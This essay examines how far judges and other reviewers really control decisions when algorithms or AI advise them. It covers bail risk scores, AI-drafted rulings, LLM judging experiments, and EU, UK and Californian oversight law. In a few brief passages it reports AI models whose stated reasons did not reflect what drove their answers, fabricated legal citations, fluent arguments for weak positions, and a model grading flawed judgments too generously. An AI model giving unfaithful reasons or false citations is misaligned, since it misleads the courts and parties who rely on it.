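A judge may overrule an algorithm's score because they think it is wrong about the defendant, or because they accept its ranking of defendants but are more lenient than whoever set the cut-off. These reasons are easy to confuse. To separate them, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested, and compared that with the number among the 80 the judge released. Some of the low scorers had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their behaviour from similar defendants who had, more or less by chance, come before more lenient judges.

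Between 2016 and 2020, judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

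The other 10%, who beat it, had similar years of experience and political affiliations to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts in the formula in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the better judges were using U while the weaker ones were reacting to ε. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also became much harsher after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

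A judge whose overrides are no better than random still controls her decisions, but the city would have less misconduct at the same release rate if she gave up some of that control. A judge can therefore have control without relying on the machine appropriately, and a high override rate is evidence only of control.

These results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the formula, but the two studies differ in their tools, courts and comparisons. The Dane County formula did worse largely because it recommended cash bail too often. A formula can rank defendants well by risk and still have a cut-off that is too severe. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by making the algorithm release as many people as the judge did.

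### Advice as cover

The strongest evidence that a recommendation can change what judges do comes from Kentucky. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants in the low and moderate risk bands, who made up 90% of cases. Judges could already see the bands, but had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that such releases became 50% more common after the law. Part of the rise may have come from judges who began using the bands after previously ignoring them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased releases without money bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the top of the moderate band.

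The formula had not changed, so judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendations gave them some protection from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but if a judge jails someone who would have behaved, nobody can tell. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever issued it.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders may have worked the same way. It could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already thought right. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) also hints at political motives. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just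 before the vote, and returned to normal soon after.

It is hard to say whether judges lose control in this way, because a judge who follows the advice may have gained or lost some freedom. A recommendation to release can help a judge who wanted to release a defendant but feared the headlines. Another judge may detain someone because it would look bad to overrule a high score.

The advice itself may also help explain why the effect was large in Kentucky and small in Dane County. The state legislature backed Kentucky's recommendation, which pointed towards release. Dane County's recommendations were often harsher than the judge's own decisions, and the judge may have seen little to gain from them.

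### What laboratory experiments add

Researchers can control the advice more tightly in a laboratory, but their participants are usually members of the public. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not. They were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm, so they did not always follow it. In another 2019 study, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

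In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans without special training to grant or deny parole. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with a one-line recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated the advice and made it right exactly half the time.

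Under that design, someone who ignored the advice would agree with it in about 50% of cases. Participants agreed with it in about 59%, the rate expected if they had adopted the advice outright a little more than one time in six and ignored it otherwise. Their accuracy was about 60% with or without advice. They were so close to guessing that occasionally following worthless advice could lower their accuracy only slightly.

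The study's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. With them, the average gap between a participant's accuracy on black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points to 11. But participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as without them, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would average gaps of about 27 points over eight decisions and 14 over 32. Chance could therefore explain most or all of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran before the study that the unequal numbers of decisions were not a problem.

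None of these participants had a defendant in front of them, a judicial career or voters to answer to. The experiments show that even untrained people do not simply copy a bare recommendation, but they cannot show how much a judge would resist one.

### Is there a rubber stamp?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges approve whatever a risk score recommends, which critics fear will happen, especially when judges have only minutes for each case. In their reading of the evidence, scores have had at most a modest effect, judges often overrule them, and in Virginia the effect shrank over time. They did not search exhaustively, and they note that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

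Judges in these courts did not rubber-stamp the recommendations wholesale, since they overrode half of those to detain. But an override rate doesn't show how often judges accept advice that is wrong. A judge could scrutinise every recommendation to detain, because detention is a serious step, and accept every recommendation to release without scrutiny. The Dane County trial is better evidence on this point because it measured errors, and there the extra agreement did no detectable harm on average.

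The review also cites evidence that judges use shortcuts and follow advice even without a machine. A 1975 study found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although judges say they weigh many factors. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best accounted for most participants' bail decisions. A judge who considers both a risk score and the prosecutor's recommendation may therefore be deciding more independently than one who listens only to the prosecutor.

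### What *Loomis* requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court considered how a judge may use a risk score. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, describes the defendant's objection that the company that made COMPAS kept the method secret, so he could not check whether the tool relied on improper factors such as gender.

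The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who uses the score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the score must include written warnings about its limitations. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Requiring independent reasons makes sense because a score alone cannot justify a sentence, but a judge can easily supply those reasons after the fact. If she starts from a high score, she will usually find enough in a long criminal record to support a long sentence. Her explanation shows that the sentence could be justified without the score, which is useful on appeal, but she might have chosen a shorter sentence if she had never seen the score. Researchers in Dane County needed a control group and hundreds of cases to detect that kind of influence,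 and an appeals court cannot make the same comparison with one defendant's file.

### From a number to a written argument

A language model could weaken this safeguard because it can also supply the independent reasons. Suppose a judge asks one for sentencing advice, and its answer discusses the offence, the defendant's record and the harm to the victim without mentioning a risk score. If she adopts that reasoning, her ruling will appear to satisfy *Loomis*, even though she may not have formed any of the reasons herself.

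A language model can also take into account police affidavits, employers' letters and psychiatric reports, which a judge could always consider but a formula that counts convictions could not. This may improve the model's advice, but it leaves the judge with fewer facts that the model lacks, and so less basis for challenging it. Some of those remaining facts, such as the defendant's manner in court, are as likely to mislead her as to help.

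The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that a number is also easier to dismiss than an argument. A judge who thinks a score is too high for a particular defendant can set it aside without rebutting any reasoning. So the judges' resistance to scores is weak evidence that they would resist a memo.

Recent experiments have put language models in the judge's place instead of having them advise the judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models did the same. It also describes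 a second experiment in which judges paid little attention to the law and were not swayed by sympathy.

If judges in the war crimes case had received the model's opinion as advice, many would have read a competent argument against their own inclination. A judge who followed that advice would have kept closer to precedent but relied less on her own judgment. Some people would call that a correction, while others would see a loss of the kind of mercy that Virginia's judges showed young defendants when they ignored the score.

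Researchers could measure how often judges would defer to the memo by borrowing the Dane County design and randomly choosing which judges see it. They would need to record what judges decide without the memo, since agreement alone would be as uninformative as the 70% figure. Some memos should also contain a planted mistake, such as a misread or missing precedent, to test whether judges accept bad advice along with good. This test would have to use mock cases, because no court could put deliberate errors into a real one.

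## May a judge let a machine write the reasons?

Court guidance in New York, which Williams summarizes, lets a judge use AI to draft a ruling as long as the judge makes the decision. This is hard to apply because judges do some of their deciding while they write. A draft gives the judge an explanation that she would still have to supply herself if she had received only a risk score.

### What written reasons do

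A judge's reasons explain why the losing side lost, give an appeals court something to review, and can affect later cases. Suppose the judge in the tenant's case refuses to dismiss the claim. She could hold that an email counts as a written demand, or that the landlord gave up the requirement by answering the email on its merits. The tenant wins the point either way. But if an appeals court adopts the first reason, it helps every tenant in the state with a similar lease, while the second helps only those whose landlords replied on the merits. A judge who picks the winner but lets a machine choose the reason is therefore also letting the machine shape the law for later cases.

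Writing the reasons also tests the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they chose a result and then found they could not justify it. The judge might first think that the tenant loses for not sending a proper demand. When the judge tries to explain why the tenant's email doesn't count, she has to deal with the landlord's reply, which disputed the amount. If she has no good answer to it, she may change the ruling. The evidence is mostly judges' own accounts, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

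### Reasons before and after the decision

Some reasons lead a judge to a decision, while others are found afterwards to support a decision she reached on other grounds. Legal realists, who think that judges respond to policy, morality and personal reactions as well as to the law, believe that many of the reasons in published opinions were found afterwards. Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment supports them. The defendant's character influenced the judges' rulings, but none of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three wrote reasons that pointed to the opposite of the result they had chosen, though they had only an hour for the whole task.

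It matters who writes a judge's reasons, even if judges often find them after deciding. The reasons still limit what a judge can do, because she can't properly issue a ruling that she can't justify in legal terms. That limit depends on justifications being hard to produce. A law clerk asked to defend a bad ruling may say that it can't be done, but a language model will probably write something. In *Automating oral argument*, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky describes asking Claude for three ways in which the constitutional amendment that ended Prohibition helped his client, in a case that had nothing to do with alcohol. Claude gave three fluent answers, but only after he told it that this was a direct order.

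If a judge already has her reasons and gives them to an AI, its draft can record what led to her decision, perhaps more clearly than she would. But when she decides first and looks for reasons afterwards, using an AI draft removes most of the effort of finding them, and that effort is what made them a check on her.

### Drafting without judgment

New York's distinction between drafting and judgment is easiest to maintain when the judge decides on her reasons before she asks for a draft. The judge in the tenant's case could ask for a draft in any of these ways.

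| What she gives the machine | What she has decided | What the machine settles or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Her ruling and an outline of her reasons | The result and the argument | The wording, including how broadly to state the rule |
| Her ruling only | The result | The argument and the wording |
| The two briefs | Nothing yet | The result, the argument and the wording |

A judge who gives the machine only her ruling and has it write the reasons still decides who wins, but she has given away much of the judgment if judging also means deciding why. A judge who gives it only the briefs can still take control by studying the file and rewriting the draft, but she may stay close to the machine's answer because she saw it before forming her own. The published ruling could read the same in each case.

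New York also advises judges to check AI output independently before relying on it. This should expose false citations, but it can't show whether the judge would have reached the same reasons herself. Another New York policy, which binds all judges and court employees, treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations and analysis. The court system approves particular tools, but Williams points out that approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. A judge still has to decide whether she can trust an approved tool with an opinion.

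Other guidance is looser. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), guidelines written by judges for American judges and their staff, gives general, non-technical advice.

### How far judges use AI

Many federal judges have tried AI, but few use it often. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 17% did so weekly and 5.4% daily. Williams adds that 30% used AI for legal research.

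Judges interested in AI may be more likely to answer, so a low response rate can bias the results even when the sample is random. If none of the judges who ignored the survey used AI, the true share would be only about 14%.

AI policies vary between judges' chambers. According to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, one in three federal judges in the study permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it. The judges also reported that adoption was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

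The survey figures cover any use of AI, including uses that have little to do with writing reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) lists jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings among the uses judges are exploring. A procedural history recounts what has happened in a case so far, and a clerk can check it against the record. Jury instructions are riskier because they tell jurors what the law is, and one badly chosen word could change a verdict. The National Center for State Courts studied judges who adopted AI early, and Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some of them use it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

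### Two rulings that judges withdrew

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors that came from AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff only verbally. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had no rules on generative AI. His law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", according to a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

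The New Jersey ruling contained quotations that did not exist. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), the Mississippi ruling referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case. Wingate, the Mississippi judge, said it was an early draft that his chambers had put on the record before the usual review. But both judges had signed their rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025).

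Neither judge described handing the decision to AI, and both may have known which side should win. But a considered ruling can't be based on an allegation that nobody made in the case. The faulty drafting also damaged the judgment, because the parties received reasons that no judge had properly adopted.

Neals has since put his ban in writing. Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025) reports that Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before it reaches him. A second clerk should notice if a draft names the wrong parties. But lawyers who share a filing often assume that a colleague has checked it, and a judge could rely on the second clerk in the same way. Even after the review, the reasons may not be the judge's own.

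### Is help safer than replacement?

Most people who would never let AI replace a judge are more comfortable with AI that helps one. They have technological, legal and psychological reasons for wanting a human in the loop:

- **Technological:** AI makes mistakes, attackers can manipulate it, and its users can't always predict what it will do, so a person should check that its output makes sense.
- **Legal:** Somebody has to be liable for harm, and only a person whom the state has appointed can decide a case in its name. The parties also have a right to a fair trial before an independent judge.
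- **Psychological:** People feel safer with a person involved and want someone to blame when things go wrong, perhaps even if the price is more errors. Assistance also looks like a sensible compromise, much as shoppers tend to choose the middle of three prices.

Critics of close assistance reply that this assumes the judge can check the machine's work. People overlook a machine's errors, and they become less vigilant and less skilled as they come to depend on it. If a judge approves whatever the machine drafts, the machine is deciding cases without the legal basis that open delegation would need. The critics think this may be worse than delegating openly, because a court may accept a less reliable tool if it expects the judge to catch the mistakes.

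They propose a clear division of labour in which AI takes over whole tasks that don't need a judge, such as sorting incoming cases, transcribing hearings and removing names from published rulings. When a person's contribution couldn't be separated from a machine's, as in a jointly written opinion, a legal system should decide openly which of them does the task, even if that means banning AI from part of a judge's work. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has suggested a less drastic rule. A government would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit the justification for public approval. The critics welcome this but expect some officials to find artificial justifications.

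The critics are right that a judge's presence doesn't make a weak tool safe. But much of their evidence comes from pilots, drivers and doctors, and judges have often overruled risk scores. It is also hard to divide the work between judge and machine. Summarising the briefs may seem clerical, but it involves selecting the facts that the judge will see. If the summary omits the landlord's reply, she could miss the tenant's best point even if she writes the whole ruling herself.

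### Do models follow the law more closely than judges?

The best argument for machine-written reasons is that they may fit the law better than a judge's own. The question in Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal was whether an army chief was guilty if he helped forces that committed atrocities but did not specifically direct his help towards the crimes. Some participants read a precedent that supported his conviction, while others read one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either sympathetic, having worked for reconciliation after the war, or unsympathetic, having ridiculed the court. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did.

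The car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* is closer to a judge's ordinary work. An injured passenger was owed $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000. The judge had to choose which state's law to apply. In one version, the court sat in Wyoming and had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other, it sat in South Dakota and had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* treats that as the state where both parties lived.

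GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the 61 federal judges. The judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Most opinions did not discuss how the cap would affect the passenger's award, though that effect may have influenced many of the judges.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors, because South Dakota's test lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. Averaged across the versions of the case, the judges followed Wyoming's fixed rule about 77% of the time and the designers' reading of South Dakota's test about 45% of the time. Much of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 may therefore come from disagreement about a vague standard. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and only about eight of them decided each version.

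Whether following precedent more strictly makes a better judge is a separate question. Posner and Saran argue that because GPT-4o decided like law students, anyone who thinks it is a better judge must prefer students to professional judges. This goes too far, because students could be better at applying precedent but worse at the rest of the job. Still, people who want judges to apply the law strictly have more reason to welcome AI drafts than those who value discretion.

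The reasons an AI gives can also fail to show what produced its answer. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide like a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and added policy arguments. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers. It was unexpectedly harsher on the sympathetic defendant, and its reasons never mentioned sympathy.

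GPT-4o dates from 2024 and could not read the longest documents whole, so it worked from summaries. In 12 of 14 reruns, mostly on newer models, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges', though a few models responded to sympathy. In the car accident case, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the older GPT-4.1 did so only half the time. All of these models now have more capable successors. Newer models in the tests tended to follow rules more strictly. If that trend has continued, current models would be better at applying settled law but no more inclined to depart from it.

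### Judgments that looked right

An exam in Poland produced much worse results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part required a full judgment on a set of facts, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100. The models could search legislation and earlier rulings, while the human candidates relied on memory. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to grade the judgments, giving it the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

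| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that did not exist, and GPT-4.1 based part of its reasoning on a problem that was not in the case. Yet the judgments looked valid at first glance, even to the examiners, who found the faults when they read closely. A busy judge might not read that closely, and GPT-4o's marks suggest that asking another model to check would not have helped.

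The Polish results conflict less with the car accident experiment than they seem to. GPT-4.1 did poorly in both. The tasks also differed: Posner and Saran had the models choose between two answers, with the arguments and authorities supplied, while the Polish exam required models to find the relevant provisions and write a whole judgment.

The exam is also weak evidence about current AI. The models date from 2025, and their search system looked for similar wording, so it sometimes retrieved provisions from the wrong statute. The examiners knew they were marking AI's work, which may have made them harsher, though they said it had not. A current model with a better search system would probably score much higher, but its remaining errors could still mislead a reader, especially if they were rare.

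The study gives some support to a division of labour, since GPT-4.1 could do much of the preparation for a judgment even though it could not write the judgment itself. On a separate set of about 100 cases, it was right about 98% of the time when it extracted formal details such as filing dates, fees and whether the parties had been notified.

### Who is speaking?

Unikowsky would let AI speak in court as well. In July 2025 he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued before the U.S. Supreme Court, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He then used a synthetic voice to read the answers aloud. He concluded that AI would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate because it responds quickly, isn't affected by nerves, and is less likely to invent cases when advocates are expected to stick to the briefs.

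His test favored Claude, because he left out a couple of questions that made no sense after its answers and judged the result himself. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, note that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Still, they found many of its answers plausible, and newer models would probably do better.

Unikowsky suggests starting with people who have no lawyer. A court could let them use AI in oral argument if they instruct it to cite only cases in the briefs. Many of them would argue better with it, which would narrow the gap between them and an opponent with a good lawyer.

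The main objection is that someone has to answer for what is said in court. Bar and Bench's *Automating oral arguments* argues that every statement there is made in someone's name, and that a lawyer can justify her reasoning and correct her mistakes in a way that a language model can't. Chan (2025), in *The humanity in justice and the limits of automated advocacy*, adds that an advocate's presence shows the parties that someone has heard them. Chan, a barrister who runs a legal AI company, also values an advocate's hesitation as a sign that she is taking the problem seriously. Unikowsky replies that a personal connection between lawyer and judge shouldn't influence a ruling that affects other people.

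His reply answers the point about presence better than the point about responsibility. A lawyer can read an AI-written brief before she signs it, but nobody can approve a live answer before the machine gives it. If the machine concedes that the tenant never sent a written demand, the tenant may lose because of a sentence that no person chose. Unikowsky's other suggestion, that AI could whisper answers to a lawyer who decides what to say, avoids this problem if the lawyer has time to think before repeating them.

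Letting AI argue a case is easier to defend than letting it write the ruling. An advocate may make the best case for a position she doesn't believe, so a good argument can be useful to the court wherever it came from. A judge who signs an opinion tells the parties why she decided as she did, and that account is untrue if she took the reasons from a draft without thinking them through.

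## When does the law treat a decision as made by a human?

European law treats a decision as human only if a person had a real influence on it, and a signature doesn't prove that. Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California each set a test for how much human involvement is enough. The result matters most to the person affected, because someone refused a loan by software usually has more rights than someone refused by a bank employee. These rules cover decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, but not a lawyer's brief, which falls under the rules on court filings.

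### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's highest court treats the article as a ban on such decisions, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

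The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences.

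Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends mostly on the word "solely", because the article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks "confirm". If the click makes the decision human, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant can't use it to demand that someone review the refusal. That would give the bank a reason to pay someone just to confirm the software's recommendations.

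### The regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they finalised in 2018. A company cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

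A regulator can check a reviewer's authority and competence from her job description and training record. It is harder to prove whether she considered the data, because she may do so for one decision and not for the next.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the software's findings. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

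### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores predict whether a person will repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

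If the court had accepted this, the woman could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed to have decided nothing. The lender had made a decision but would not normally know how the score came about. The court avoided this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It went through three conditions, all of which must hold for Article 22 to apply:

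1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that this was true of the score.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

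Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. Such a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

### A human who nearly always agrees

The CJEU applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part, so it did not have to consider how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application. The bank's behaviour mattered only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected the applicant. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that an employee who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 has made no decision.

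This could make the ruling stricter than the regulators' test. An employee may satisfy the regulators by reading every file, but if low scorers are still refused almost every time, the score itself may count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this part of the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The same score might not count as a decision if a lender gives it little weight.

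The finding also concerned only applicants with low scores, so an overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose software recommends approving 150 applications and refusing 50, and a loan officer overturns ten of the approvals and one of the refusals. She agrees with the software on 94.5% of all applications but on 98% of the refusals, and an applicant with a low score would cite the second figure.

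However, neither figure measures how much the recommendation influenced the loan officer. As in the Dane County bail trial, the person and the formula may agree because they have seen the same facts, here the applicant's payslips. Banks have little reason to record what the officer would have decided without the recommendation, so a court will probably have to infer her reliance on it from how often she agrees with it.

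It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that runs its own scoring software. The court was partly worried that when two companies were involved, neither would give the applicant an explanation, but a bank with its own software can supply one. However, the court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on who owns the software. A bank could also evade Article 22 by describing its own score as mere preparation for an employee's decision, and the court wanted to prevent that kind of evasion.

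The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A formula alone would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh its interests against the customer's. The ruling strengthens the right to an explanation, which SCHUFA had resisted, but does not settle how much human review takes a decision outside Article 22.

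### The UK and California

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but the government can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count.

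The Act also reduces the legal consequences of a decision counting as automated. UK companies may now automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person, accept representations, provide human intervention on request and allow a challenge. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If a UK bank's human check isn't meaningful, the bank will usually owe the applicant these safeguards, but it won't have broken a general ban.

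California's privacy regulator has written the most specific definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must do or have three things:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
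- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Lending counts as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts data that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law, so many loan applications will fall outside the rules.

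### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machinery or toys, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) explains that they also include tools that help courts establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case. This entry covers tools used by courts or on their behalf, so a judge's drafting assistant could be high-risk, while a lawyer's usually would not be.

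Article 14 sets the requirements for human oversight of these systems. Most of its duties fall on the company that develops the system (the provider) rather than the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

The first paragraph requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second gives the purpose of this oversight as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

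The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **(a)** understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- **(b)** remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output;
- **(c)** interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
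- **(d)** decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- **(e)** intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The fifth paragraph concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although police and border authorities may be exempt where lawmakers consider this disproportionate.

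Only the fifth paragraph requires people to check each result before anyone acts on it (a "gate," in Baum and Laux's terms). The rest of Article 14 gives overseers the ability to step in, and what Baum and Laux call a "switch" is enough to satisfy the fourth paragraph. A system could meet Article 14 even if its overseers let most of its output through unread, so compliance doesn't show that a person made any particular decision.

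The Act names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, and its drafters evidently knew that reviewers tend to defer to machines. But it only requires that overseers be kept aware of this tendency. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support those people, and to monitor how the system operates.

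### What each law requires of the reviewer

The table compares the four regimes. The UK column covers the Act alone, and its regulator's guidance can fill some of the gaps.

| | EU: Article 22, as regulators read it | UK: 2025 Act | California: privacy rules | EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | Not specified | To make or change the decision | To override or reverse the output |
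| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Not specified | How to interpret and use the output | The system's limits, automation bias and how to read the output |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though "support" could include it |
| Access to information | All the relevant data | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | Tools for interpreting the output |
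| Actual review | Yes | Implied by "meaningful" | Yes, with analysis | Monitoring of the system, but review of every result only for remote identification |

None of the four sets a minimum time for review. A court could still find that a reviewer with ten seconds per case can't have considered all the relevant data, but the employer decides how many cases she gets, with no fixed limit. This is a serious omission, since reviewers are usually short of time.

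### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment, from August 2, 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, often called the AI Omnibus. It moved the date to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The law attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation.

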